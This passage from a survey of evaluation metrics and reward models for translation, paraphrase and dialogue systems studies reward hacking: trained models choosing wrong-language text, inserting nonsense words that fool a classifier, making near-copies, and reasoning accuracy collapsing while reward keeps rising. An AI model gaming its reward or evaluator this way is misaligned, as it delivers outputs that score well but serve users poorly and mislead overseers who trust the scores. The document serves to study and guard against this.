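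Kocmi and colleagues report a pattern that may explain BLEU's false alarms. In a large collection of human judgments, a gain of two BLEU points matched the human verdict about 90% of the time when the two systems were successive versions of one system, but only about 55% of the time when they were unrelated, barely above chance. BLEU works best when the compared systems use similar wording, and choosing outputs with a neural metric can change the wording a lot. This makes it hard to choose a separate evaluation metric, because the metrics that agree best with people tend to be neural networks trained on similar data, while the most different metric agrees with people poorly.

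Interference also undermines the usual way of interpreting the size of a gain. Kocmi and colleagues compared score differences with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of systems and published a table that converts score differences into expected agreement with people. According to the table, when two systems differ by about 0.94 points on the 2022 version of COMET, people would agree with the metric's ranking 90% of the time. When Pombal and colleagues used COMET for MBR decoding into Chinese, COMET rose by 1.16 points, but BLEURT fell slightly. They consider the 90% figure an overestimate in such cases.

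### Relying on human judgment

Developers validate metrics on the outputs of existing systems, so someone has to collect human ratings of a newly optimized system's outputs to find out whether the metric is still accurate for that system. A team with enough of those ratings can use them to score the system directly and no longer needs the metric. Without them, the team can measure $\Delta M$ but cannot tell how much of it is $\Delta Q$.

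WMT, an annual conference that runs the best-known translation competition, has moved in this direction. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers ranked systems with automated metrics but warned that the results may be biased toward systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. They said a human ranking would replace it. For the following year's competition, WMT (2026) decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Kocmi and colleagues, who give advice on choosing metrics, also write that only human evaluation can guarantee an improvement, though they add that human ratings are noisy when two systems are close in quality.

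Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more theoretical case against one class of metrics. A translation model assigns a score, usually a probability, to each pair of an input $x$ and a possible output $y$, and the system prints the highest-scoring output it can find. A reference-free metric $\mathcal{M}$ also assigns a score to each such pair. It can therefore serve as a translation model itself:

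$$g_{\mathcal{M}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathcal{M}(x, y)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all possible outputs. By definition, no system can score higher than $g_{\mathcal{M}}$. If researchers treat the metric as the measure of progress, they already have the best possible system, and all that remains is to search for its outputs more efficiently. A translation that is better than the metric's top choice will still get a lower score.

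A reference-based metric is harder to exploit in this way when the system is in use, because no human reference is available. MBR decoding can only approximate one by using the system's other outputs as references. But references are available during training, so a reference-based reward can be exploited too.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a particular translation model, so they used that model to translate. For COMET-QE, they generated candidates with another model and kept the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, a metric for summaries, they built each summary by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most.

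Each method beat every existing system on the metric it targeted, often by a wide margin. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But the outputs were often average or worse on reference-based metrics. In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but only has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means tomcat, and Prism-src scored a translation about a "powerful cat" higher (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6).

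Deutsch and colleagues treated each metric's optimized outputs as references and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. The average correlation between this similarity and the metric's own scores was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. The researchers conclude that scoring a system with a reference-free metric is roughly the same as measuring how closely the system agrees with the model inside the metric.

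These correlations don't prove that the metric is biased toward the outputs optimized for it. If those outputs are reasonably good, better systems will resemble them more and also score higher on the metric, even without such a bias. In 2021, Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that similarity to Prism-src's own translations distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias can exist without changing those rankings.

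The formal argument made by Deutsch and colleagues also applies to human raters, which they do not intend. A person's score is also a function of the input $x$ and the output $y$, so there is some text that this person would rate highest. That does not make human judgment worthless. The objection to a metric has to be that its highest-scoring texts are bad, which has to be tested by experiment. Their evidence on this is indirect, because they found new human ratings too expensive and used reference-based metrics to judge quality.

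Deutsch and colleagues do not call for human-only evaluation. They recommend paying people to write references and keeping reference-free metrics as diagnostic tools for studying how a model behaves. Kocmi and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, with the reference-free CometKiwi as the main metric, because a bad reference cannot distort its scores. In their data, CometKiwi ranked 81.5% of system pairs the same way people did, the highest figure for any metric they tested, compared with 70.3% for BLEU. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement on existing systems, while Deutsch and colleagues are concerned with what happens once developers optimize for the score.

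Choosing translations by metric score can select text in the wrong language. WMT's 2026 competition had ten language pairs with no human references, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built substitutes (*In the Blind*, 2026). They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used reference-free metrics to pick the best version of each. An early version of their selector, which combined MetricX and CometKiwi, picked 154 documents that a language-identification program labeled as being in the wrong language. The program was wrong about nine of these, mistaking Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent text in a related or neighboring language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

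Kanojia and colleagues also checked the metrics against the previous year's human ratings. Among the translations that people had rated best, MetricX scores correlated at 0.50 with the human scores, and CometKiwi scores at only 0.07. Correlations shrink when texts are similar in quality, so the low figure is consistent with CometKiwi's good record at ranking whole systems. But it matters for optimization, which requires choosing among texts that are already good.

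Human evaluation has problems besides its cost. Gehrmann points to evidence that reinforcement learning can produce errors that people find increasingly hard to notice, and says that metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many settings. Human raters can also share a reward model's errors. If the model learned from raters who overrated confident answers, similar raters will probably overrate the system trained on it.

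### Making the reward robust

Supporters of a repaired reward want to prevent the problem, because a held-out metric or a panel of raters can reveal it only after training has produced a bad system. If the reward's average error stayed the same however strongly training optimized the reward, $\Delta e$ would be zero, the training score would measure real progress, and the same metric could safely serve as both reward and evaluation.

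One general approach is to make the reward pessimistic. A 2026 review of the statistics of these methods, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes replacing the estimated reward $\hat{r}(x,y)$ with $\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$, where $s$ measures the estimate's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious to be. A text then earns a high reward only if its estimated reward is high and fairly certain. *Mending the Holes* takes another approach for translation, which is to find the specific errors that a metric misses and add separate checks for them.

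Some evidence suggests that robustness and accuracy are different properties. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ordinary reward models with ones trained to withstand texts designed to fool them. The reward model with the most of this training did worse than the ordinary one on validation data, but the chatbots trained with it were better. If that holds generally, the usual practice of choosing a reward by its agreement with human ratings selects for the wrong property.

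The best premise for this position, from Gehrmann's work, is that metrics and reward models are the same kind of program. If so, every improvement to one should help the other, and metric researchers may have already studied much of the reward hacking that developers now face.

To show that the two fields ignore each other, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and classified the works they cited by keywords in the title or abstract. In papers on reward models, almost 40% of citations went to work on rewards or reinforcement learning, while in papers on metrics, 15% to 20% went to other work on metrics. Both shares are higher than the share of citations between the fields. He warns against reading too much into the exact percentages, since he chose keywords to avoid false matches and so missed some relevant papers. The pattern was similar when he used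 only the top 100 or 200 papers.

He also ran two small experiments to show what each field could learn from the other. The first was the comparison of CometKiwi with GPT-4o on a reward-model benchmark. CometKiwi won on English to German (68% against 61%) as well as English to Chinese, but over all four language directions it averaged 68% and GPT-4o about 72%. This shows that a small, old metric can compete with a far larger model, but not that it is a better judge overall.

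In the second experiment, Gehrmann asked several large language models whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article, using the same instructions given to human annotators. The models' answers correlated with the human labels at 0.42 to 0.50. A dedicated metric, trained on labels from the same collection, reached 0.59. He takes this as a reason for developers of reward models to test specialized metrics before assuming that a general-purpose judge is good enough.

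In this experiment, each language model matched the human label between 70% and 74% of the time, but two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time. Judges that accurate would agree only about 60% of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the excess probably comes from mistakes in the human labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even so, if a team followed the advice to report a second metric by training on one of these judges and evaluating with the other, the check would be much less independent than one might expect of models from different companies.

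Gehrmann thinks a reward model that cannot be hacked is probably impossible. Citing Goodhart's law, he recommends that researchers working on reward models and on metrics share their methods for collecting data and testing scorers, but that neither tool should replace the other. He also worries that if the two fields merged completely, a few benchmarks would determine the direction of everyone's research.

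He also gives a practical reason for keeping the reward and the evaluation metric separate. A company's reward model reflects that company's policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, but an evaluation metric needs definitions that other organizations can understand and apply.

The main difficulty with repairing a reward is knowing when the repair is finished. The reward's own score cannot show this, because it rises whether or not the repair worked. *Mending the Holes* therefore reports other metrics and a human evaluation alongside the metric it trained on. Repairs can also introduce new errors. Kanojia and colleagues eliminated every wrong-language choice by subtracting a penalty when the language-identification program flagged a text, but the program confused Indonesian with Malay, so the penalty also lowered the scores of correct Indonesian translations.

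A small amount of outside information may be enough to repair a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was rewarded according to how an evaluator model answered questions about its solutions to reasoning problems. With long enough training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. It is unclear how far this result applies to translation and conversation, where there is rarely a single correct answer.

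### Where the positions disagree

Much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments can establish, most basically whether the trained score still tracks quality after optimization. Those who train and evaluate on one metric need $\Delta e$ to be small compared with $\Delta Q$. Whether it is may well depend on the task, the metric and the length of training.

Evaluation with a held-out metric depends on that metric's errors being independent of the reward metric's errors on the optimized system's outputs. Agreement between the two metrics cannot establish this, since they would also agree if both overrated the same texts. Human ratings are needed to tell whether the texts are good or both metrics overrate them.

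It is harder to settle whether a reward can be made safe to optimize, because a test covers only as much training as someone has tried. A repaired reward might still track quality after 500 updates but no longer do so after 5,000. Supporters of repair could reasonably answer that a developer needs the reward to work only for the length of the training run.

Average quality scores also do not capture variety, because metrics and human raters usually score one text at a time. A model that gives every customer the same polite, well-written reply could score highly with both, even though anyone who read a hundred of its replies would immediately notice the repetition.

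## Paraphrase generation: does a higher reward mean a better paraphrase?

A paraphrasing program rewrites a sentence in different words without changing its meaning. Companies can use such programs to vary a chatbot's stock replies, and researchers use them to produce training data or test whether other systems can handle reworded input. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do," which have the same meaning but no words in common.

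A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, reads well and differs from the input in wording. A sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, can measure similarity of meaning. A classifier trained on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can score fluency. One minus the BLEU score between the output and the input measures difference in wording. None of these metrics needs a reference paraphrase, so a developer can combine them into a reward and train on any collection of sentences.

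The same convenience can lead to circular evaluation. Readers want to know about the paraphrases' meaning, fluency and wording, and developers can report on these most easily by reusing the metrics they trained with.

### How PUP builds its reward

Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a clear example. Their system, PUP, learns without any pairs of matching sentences. Its reward for rewriting input $x$ as $y$ is

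$$r(x,y) = 0.4\, r_{\text{sim}}(x,y) + 0.3\, r_{\text{flu}}(y) + 0.3\, r_{\text{diff}}(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{sim}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two sentences' encodings from the Universal Sentence Encoder network. The fluency score $r_{\text{flu}}$ comes from a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. For $r_{\text{diff}}$, Siddique and colleagues average two values of 1 − BLEU between input and output, one for single words and one for word pairs.

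A plain weighted sum would be easy to exploit, so they add thresholds:

| Rule | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|
| Similarity counts as 0 if it is above 0.98 | Copying the input |
| Similarity counts as 0 if it is below 0.3 | Writing an unrelated sentence |
| Fluency counts as 0 if it is below 0.3 | Stringing together relevant words without grammar |
| Difference counts as 0 unless similarity and fluency are both at least 0.3 | Using random words to look different |

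If the input has a fluency score of 0.95, an exact copy would earn 0.4 + 0.285 = 0.685 without the upper limit on similarity, but earns only 0.285 with it.

A near-copy still earns a high reward, however. Suppose the system changes one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence, and the similarity is 0.97. Nine of the ten words and seven of the nine word pairs still match, so the difference score is about 0.16 and the total reward is about 0.72, not far below the average of 0.768 that PUP reached after training. The rule also depends only on the encoder's estimate of similarity in meaning, so a thorough rewrite with an estimate of 0.99 would lose its similarity reward, as a copy does.

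Training starts from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress sentences and reconstruct them. Its reconstructions are rough paraphrases, and PUP follows them at first. With each pass through the data, PUP then generates one more word on its own, counting back from the end of the sentence, much as MIXER does. In a test without the VAE stage, the reward stayed low and fluctuated randomly.

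After each training pass, Siddique and colleagues checked the model on validation data and saved the version with the highest reward. They used the same reward to train the model and choose the final version, then reported it as a result.

### PUP's reward beside its human ratings

Siddique and colleagues compared PUP with two older systems, CGMH and UPSA, which search for a paraphrase by repeatedly editing the input sentence. They calculated the reward for each system on questions from the website Quora. They also had people rate 300 randomly selected paraphrases for difference from the input, fluency and similarity of meaning. Three people rated each paraphrase on a scale of 1 to 5.

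| Measure | CGMH | UPSA | PUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.502 | 0.563 | 0.768 |
| Difference, metric | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Difference, human rating | 3.14 | 2.96 | 3.27 |
| Fluency, metric | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Fluency, human rating | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.42 |
| Similarity, metric | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Similarity, human rating | 2.97 | 3.89 | 4.09 |

PUP ranks first on every row, which is evidence that training on the reward produced better paraphrases. The examples are consistent with this. PUP paraphrased "how can i work in microsoft" as "how do i get a job at microsoft." For a question about the best shampoo for dandruff, PUP's output was still about dandruff, while UPSA's was about oily skin and CGMH's was about sciatica.

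The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The metrics run from 0 to 1 and the ratings from 1 to 5, and equal steps on one scale may not match equal steps on the other. A gain of 0.28 on one and 0.31 on the other therefore doesn't show that the two agree. We also can't divide the ratings by 5 and treat any remaining difference as inflation in the metrics.

But PUP's lead over UPSA can be compared with the gap between CGMH and UPSA, because neither of those two systems trained on PUP's reward. For similarity of meaning, the raters scored UPSA 0.92 points above CGMH and PUP 0.20 above UPSA, about a fifth of the earlier gap. On the encoder's scale, PUP's lead was about two-thirds of the earlier gap (0.13 against 0.19). For difference in wording, PUP's lead over UPSA was 1.7 times CGMH's lead over UPSA according to the raters, and about 7 times according to the metric.

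The classifier and the raters disagree most on fluency. The classifier scores CGMH and UPSA almost identically, but the raters clearly preferred UPSA, by 0.25 points. The classifier also scores PUP far higher than UPSA, while the raters' scores for those two differ by only 0.07 points.

On all three properties, PUP's lead is larger on the metric than in the human ratings, relative to the gap between systems that did not train on the metric. Circularity would produce this pattern. A ceiling on the human scale could partly explain it, since a fluency rating of 4.35 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement, but a ceiling doesn't explain the pattern for difference in wording, where every rating is near 3.

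The gap of 0.07 may not be real. Siddique and colleagues report confidence intervals of ±0.027 and ±0.033 for the two fluency ratings, but margins that narrow look more like standard errors for 900 ratings. If they are, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Yet fluency accounts for 0.069 of PUP's 0.205-point lead over UPSA in total reward, or about a third. Difference in wording accounts for 0.084 and similarity for 0.052.

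### The copying penalty in iBLEU

PUP's other results use BLEU, ROUGE and iBLEU, which compare the output with a human-written paraphrase that training never used. BLEU and ROUGE alone have an obvious weakness here. A paraphrase often shares many words with its input, so a system can score well by returning the input unchanged. iBLEU subtracts a penalty for copying:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(y, r) - (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(y, x)$$

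where $y$ is the output, $r$ the human-written paraphrase and $x$ the input. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 0.8 or 0.9.

The second term, which iBLEU subtracts, measures nearly the same thing as PUP's difference reward, since both are based on BLEU between output and input. Training has already pushed this term down, so iBLEU is not an independent metric, although it looks like one in the results table.

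On the Quora data, PUP scored 14.91 in iBLEU and UPSA scored 12.02. Siddique and colleagues don't state $\alpha$, but for any assumed value, the contribution of each iBLEU term can be calculated from the BLEU scores (19.68 for PUP and 18.18 for UPSA). If $\alpha$ was 0.9, a better match with the human paraphrases accounts for 1.35 points of PUP's 2.89-point lead, and less copying for the other 1.54. Less copying is a real improvement, but the reward used to train PUP already measured it.

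The scores without this overlap are less impressive. PUP led by 1.5 points in BLEU and 3.3 in ROUGE-1, but trailed slightly in ROUGE-2 (30.47 against 30.69). On a collection of Twitter posts, its lead was much larger, with a BLEU score of 13.03 against 6.87.

Even with the penalty, iBLEU can favor copying. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger, 2022) included a baseline that returns its input unchanged. This baseline scored 21.14 in iBLEU, while the paper's reinforcement learning system scored 14.43. The input had a BLEU score of 51.42 against the human paraphrases, and with $\alpha$ at 0.8, even the maximum penalty of 20 points was too small to offset that.

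### Rewards in three other systems

Other paraphrasing systems differ widely in how much their evaluation overlaps with their reward.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mostly kept the training reward separate from the evaluation metrics. They first trained a neural network, the evaluator, to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, using question pairs labeled as matching or non-matching. They then used the evaluator's score for the input and output as the reward. They measured the results with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, BLEU, METEOR and human ratings, none of which had been a reward for this system.

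They also trained the same generator with ROUGE-2 as the reward, which allows a direct test of the mismatch argument, that a system should train on the metric it will be judged by. On the larger of two Quora training sets, the results were:

| Training | ROUGE-2 | Human rating for relevance | Human rating for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 36.07 | 3.23 | 4.55 |
| Then ROUGE-2 as reward | 37.33 | 3.56 | 4.61 |
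| Then learned evaluator as reward | 38.11 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

Training on ROUGE-2 improved the model by every measure, including the human ones. But the model trained on the learned evaluator did better, even on ROUGE-2. With the smaller training set, the gap in ROUGE-2 was wider, 31.09 against 27.50. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the evaluator learned from 160,000 non-matching pairs that ROUGE-2 could not use, and because Li, Jiang and colleagues rescaled the evaluator's rewards in a way that did not help when ROUGE was the reward. Still, ROUGE-2 was not the best reward for raising ROUGE-2 scores in this case.

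Neither the evaluator nor the raters scored how much a paraphrase differed from the input. The raters judged only closeness in meaning and fluency, so a near-copy could have earned top marks. The training of a second version of the system is also less independent of its evaluation than that of the first. This version trains its evaluator only on matching pairs and uses ROUGE-L to decide how far a human paraphrase should outscore the model's own. ROUGE-L is closely related to two of the reported metrics, though it was not itself reported.

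At the other extreme, Garg, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) report the training reward in the main results table of *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning*, along with the four scores it averages. They wanted to vary the replies of customer support agents. The reward is the plain average of BERTScore similarity to the agent's actual reply, a learned score for how well the reply fits the conversation (which they call textual entailment), 1 − BLEU for difference in wording, and the score from a fluency classifier.

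Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.722 to 0.753. A model trained on conversations without keywords from the agent's reply averaged 0.744, and Garg and colleagues report that the difference between 0.753 and 0.744 is highly significant. That shows only that training raised the reward by more than chance would. They also had two people rate 200 samples, so the changes can be compared one by one.

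| Property | Metric before RL | Metric after RL | Human rating before RL | Human rating after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.732 | 0.671 | 3.55 | 3.74 |
| Fit with the conversation | 0.731 | 0.726 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| Difference in wording | 0.560 | 0.742 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Fluency | 0.867 | 0.873 | 4.60 | 4.44 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.753 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

The trained model has a higher average on both the metric and the human ratings, and Garg and colleagues conclude that their metric is consistent with the annotators' judgments. But on three of the four properties, the metric and the human rating moved in opposite directions. The net gain in reward came entirely from the score for difference in wording, because the other three scores together fell.

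With 200 samples and ratings this spread out, the changes in similarity and fit could be noise. The gain in difference is too large to be noise, and the drop in fluency is borderline. The metric also ranks the two main models without reinforcement learning in the opposite order from the raters. The model without keywords scores higher on the metric than the one Garg and colleagues used as their starting point (0.744 against 0.722), but the raters scored it clearly lower (3.56 against 3.85). Garg and colleagues chose their starting point despite its lower metric score because they reasoned that the other model's lead came mainly from difference in wording.

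Sancheti and colleagues studied a more specialized task, in which the user specifies whether the paraphrase should mean exactly the same as the input, be more general or be more specific. Part of the reward is the probability that a classifier trained to recognize these relations assigns to the requested one. The rest comes from MoverScore, a similarity metric, and from 1 − BLEU, with PUP's similarity limits of 0.3 and 0.98. The paper also reports "consistency," the percentage of outputs for which the same classifier predicts the requested relation.

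With the classifier as the only reward, consistency rose from 65.53% to 96.75%. Human-written paraphrases score only 81.55%, because the classifier makes mistakes. A system that paraphrased as well as people would therefore score about 82%, and a score far above that suggests the system is gaming the metric.

The outputs show that a higher reward did not always mean a better paraphrase. When told to produce a more specific version of a sentence about a man and a woman walking through a wooded area, one version of the system wrote about "a desert man and a woman." Another output ended with girls who "play outside with mexico." The classifier scored these sentences as more specific because of the added words, which make no sense to a reader. For more general paraphrases, the system learned to drop most of the content, as in "a shirtless man escorts it."

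Adding the similarity and difference rewards hardly helped, since consistency stayed at 93.60% and the odd words remained. A few stray words presumably leave a sentence well within the permitted range of similarity. Sancheti and colleagues then penalized outputs whose relation to the input a second classifier could guess from the output alone, which lowered consistency to 68.61%.

This last change sharply lowered the automatic score, but the final system did best of the models tested in a human check of 25 outputs per model. It had the right relation in 16 outputs (64%), compared with 12 (48%) for a model trained on human examples, whose automatic score was slightly higher (70.24%). With so few outputs, this lead is weak evidence. The human check did not include the version that scored 96.75% on the automatic metric.

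The four studies report these scores:

| Study | Reported scores that were also rewards | Reported scores outside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Siddique and colleagues | Similarity, fluency, difference and their total; iBLEU in part | BLEU, ROUGE, human ratings |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues, learned evaluator | None | ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, human ratings |
| Garg and colleagues | All four scores and their average | Human ratings |
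| Sancheti and colleagues | Consistency and difference; iBLEU in part | BLEU, human ratings |

### Metrics designed for paraphrases

A better metric might reduce the problem. Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, proposed BERT-iBLEU, which needs no human-written paraphrase:

$$\text{BERT-iBLEU} = \left(\frac{\beta \cdot B^{-1} + (1 - S)^{-1}}{\beta + 1}\right)^{-1}$$

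where $B$ is the BERTScore between input and output, $S$ is the BLEU score between them, and $\beta$ is 4. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. An exact copy has $S = 1$ and scores 0, however well it keeps the meaning.

Niu and colleagues tested BERT-iBLEU on pairs of paraphrases that people had compared. When both annotators preferred the same paraphrase, BERT-iBLEU also scored it higher 68.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for BLEU and 39.4% for iBLEU. But every pair included a paraphrase from their own system, which usually won. Always choosing that system would have matched about 57% of the individual votes that were not ties, so a fairer baseline for the 68.9% is about 57%, or higher for the pairs where annotators agreed.

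"Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models" used BERT-iBLEU both to rerank candidate paraphrases for its system's training data and to evaluate that system. The system scored 83.1 on Quora questions, against 68.7 for a model trained on paraphrase pairs. People preferred its paraphrase in 41% of cases and the other model's in 31%. As with PUP, people and the metric favored the same system, but the gap in the metric doesn't show how large the human preference is.

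The same study shows that the older metrics can fail badly. On the Quora data, returning the input unchanged gave the highest BLEU and ROUGE scores. Its BLEU score was 30.4, compared with 14.1 for the system that people preferred. It also had the highest published iBLEU score, 24.3, but that figure is probably a mistake. iBLEU is meant to penalize copying from the input, yet every iBLEU score in the table is about 0.9 times the BLEU score minus the same 3.04 points, as if all systems copied equally. With the full penalty, the unchanged input would score about 17.4.

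Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, compared metrics with human scores on English Twitter posts and Chinese bank customers' questions. These are some of the correlations:

| Metric | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| iBLEU | 0.013 | 0.155 |
| BERTScore between input and output | 0.491 | 0.397 |
| BERT-iBLEU | 0.488 | 0.393 |
| ParaScore without a human paraphrase | 0.492 | 0.398 |
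| ParaScore | 0.522 | 0.492 |

BLEU against a human-written paraphrase had a slightly negative correlation with human judgments on the English data (−0.119). This also weakens the evidence for PUP, because the automatic scores that overlap least with its reward are poor guides to what people think of a paraphrase.

ParaScore is the researchers' own metric. It adds a similarity term and a difference term:

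$$\text{ParaScore} = \max\big(\text{Sim}(x,y),\, \text{Sim}(r,y)\big) + \omega \cdot D(d)$$

Sim is BERTScore, $\omega$ is a weight, and $d$ is the edit distance between input and output, scaled to between 0 and 1. The function $D$ rises from −1 for an exact copy to 0.35 at $d = 0.35$ and then stays flat.

The flat part comes from an experiment in which Shen, Liu and colleagues picked pairs of paraphrases that were about equally similar in meaning to the input but differed from it in wording by different amounts. When at least one of the pair was within an edit distance of 0.35, people tended to prefer the more different one, with a correlation of 0.635 in English and 0.655 in Chinese. When both were beyond 0.35, the correlation was close to zero (0.021 and 0.025), so further differences in wording had little bearing on which one people preferred.

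The rewards in PUP and in the customer support system have no such limit. Each drop in word overlap raises the reward as long as the other conditions hold. In both systems, difference in wording was the largest source of the gain. Some of that gain may well have come from changes that make a paraphrase no better, but we cannot tell how much because these systems measured difference with BLEU rather than edit distance.

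Shen, Liu and colleagues also sorted the English paraphrases into four groups by their distance from the input. Metrics that compare output with input agreed less with human judgments as the distance grew, with a sharp drop in the most distant group. Rewarding difference pushes a system toward these distant paraphrases, so the similarity metric that should stop it from changing the meaning is least reliable where training relies on it most.

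ParaScore's own advantage is uncertain. Without a human paraphrase to compare against, it does no better than plain BERTScore on the original data. It scores higher only after the researchers add copied inputs to the data and give them a human score of 0 (0.496 against 0.316 in English). BERT-iBLEU drops to 0.327 on the extended data, which is odd, since it should also score copies as 0. Shen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adding copies is an artificial test and call for a better benchmark.

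*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, lists reinforcement learning among the uses of reference-free metrics. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes the version of ParaScore that doesn't use human paraphrases in its collection of evaluation metrics. A team that used this version as both reward and evaluation metric would face the same question PUP faced at the start, whether a higher reward means a better paraphrase.

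### Recent systems

Reward and evaluation still commonly overlap. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to rephrase factual questions so that other models answer them wrongly. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, checks whether each rephrasing keeps the meaning, and those that fail get a reward of 0. Further rewards go to rephrasings that differ from the others written for the same question (not from the question itself) and to those that lead a question-answering model into an error.

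The paper reports diversity and consistency of meaning, using the same definitions and the same judge as in training. Training raised consistency from 64.68% to 87.46% and average diversity from 0.900 to 0.931. DeepSeek-V3, the judge, reached 96.41% consistency with only a prompt, but it was grading its own paraphrases.

Judge errors are especially harmful with the third reward. If a rephrasing subtly changes the question and the judge misses it, the answering model will probably give an answer that no longer matches the original, and the paraphraser will receive a high reward for a bad paraphrase. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may affect their results, though some of their data suggests that these errors were not the main cause. On one test set, single rephrasings caused errors on 55% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B had originally answered correctly, but on only 6% for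 GPT-5. If most of the rephrasings had changed the question, GPT-5 should have failed much more often.

They also ran a test that depends less on the reward. They fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on the paraphrases and tested it on rewordings by several models. On rewordings by Qwen2.5-32B, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every version rose from 6.33% to 18.72%. This shows the paraphrases are useful as training data, but the main comparison is with the model without fine-tuning, so ordinary paraphrases might have helped too.

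Thresholds like PUP's are also still used. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a model rewrites sentences to make them harder to translate. An early version of the reward kept rising as similarity to the original approached 1, and the model learned to make only minimal edits. The researchers replaced it with a fixed bonus of 0.5 for any similarity of at least 0.70 and a penalty of 0.5 below that, so staying closer to the original than the threshold required earned no extra reward.

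*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) does keep a reward that rises with similarity above a threshold, but it measures similarity to a human-written answer that the model is not given, so copying the input is not an easy way to earn a high reward. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) has a rule much like PUP's last one, rewarding variety only in rewrites that have passed a check on the task itself.

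Several recent studies evaluate with something other than the reward. *SMCLM* (2025) measures similarity with a different sentence encoder from the one used in training. This is an improvement, though the two encoders may share errors. In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), people ranked the outputs of four models for 260 inputs. The model trained on human preferences ranked first in 40% of cases according to the paper's text, or 49% according to a figure caption, compared with 33% for the same kind of model without that training.

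In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) tested whether paraphrases are useful for training language models. They trained a small model to rewrite web pages into better training text. Its reward combines a quality score from an LLM with three yes-or-no conditions: a BERTScore of at least 0.65 with the original, the same text structure, and a length of at most 1.25 times the original. They then trained language models from scratch on a mixture of original and rewritten pages and tested them on 22 tasks, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge.

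For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.286 with original pages alone to 0.297 with the rewritten pages added, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pages rewritten by a prompted model 70 times larger gave 0.290. The gains are small, but they appeared at all three model sizes tested, and the reward did not directly influence the tasks. Such a test measures whether a whole collection of paraphrases serves one purpose, so it can miss faults that would bother a human reader but have little effect on language model training.

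## Dialogue: rewards where many replies are right

A reply in a conversation has far more freedom than a paraphrase, which must keep the meaning of its input. If a friend suggests seeing a movie, someone might accept, ask what is showing or say that they have homework. These replies are all reasonable, but they have different meanings and may not share a single word, and a human-written reference contains only one of them.

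Developers can check whether a dialogue system has completed a definite task, such as booking a table, but open-ended chat has no such test. Researchers have instead trained chatbots with rewards based on hand-written rules, learned metrics and the reactions of human users. Some recent work also uses simulated users.

### Word overlap in conversation

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether metrics borrowed from translation and summarization work for conversation. The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and collected five replies to each: one written by a person, three generated by dialogue models, and one random line from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5.

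The first two columns of numbers below give each metric's rank correlation with the average human rating. The third comes from *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017), which later reanalyzed the Twitter data.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu | Twitter, speaker markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 | 0.065 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.122 | 0.139 |
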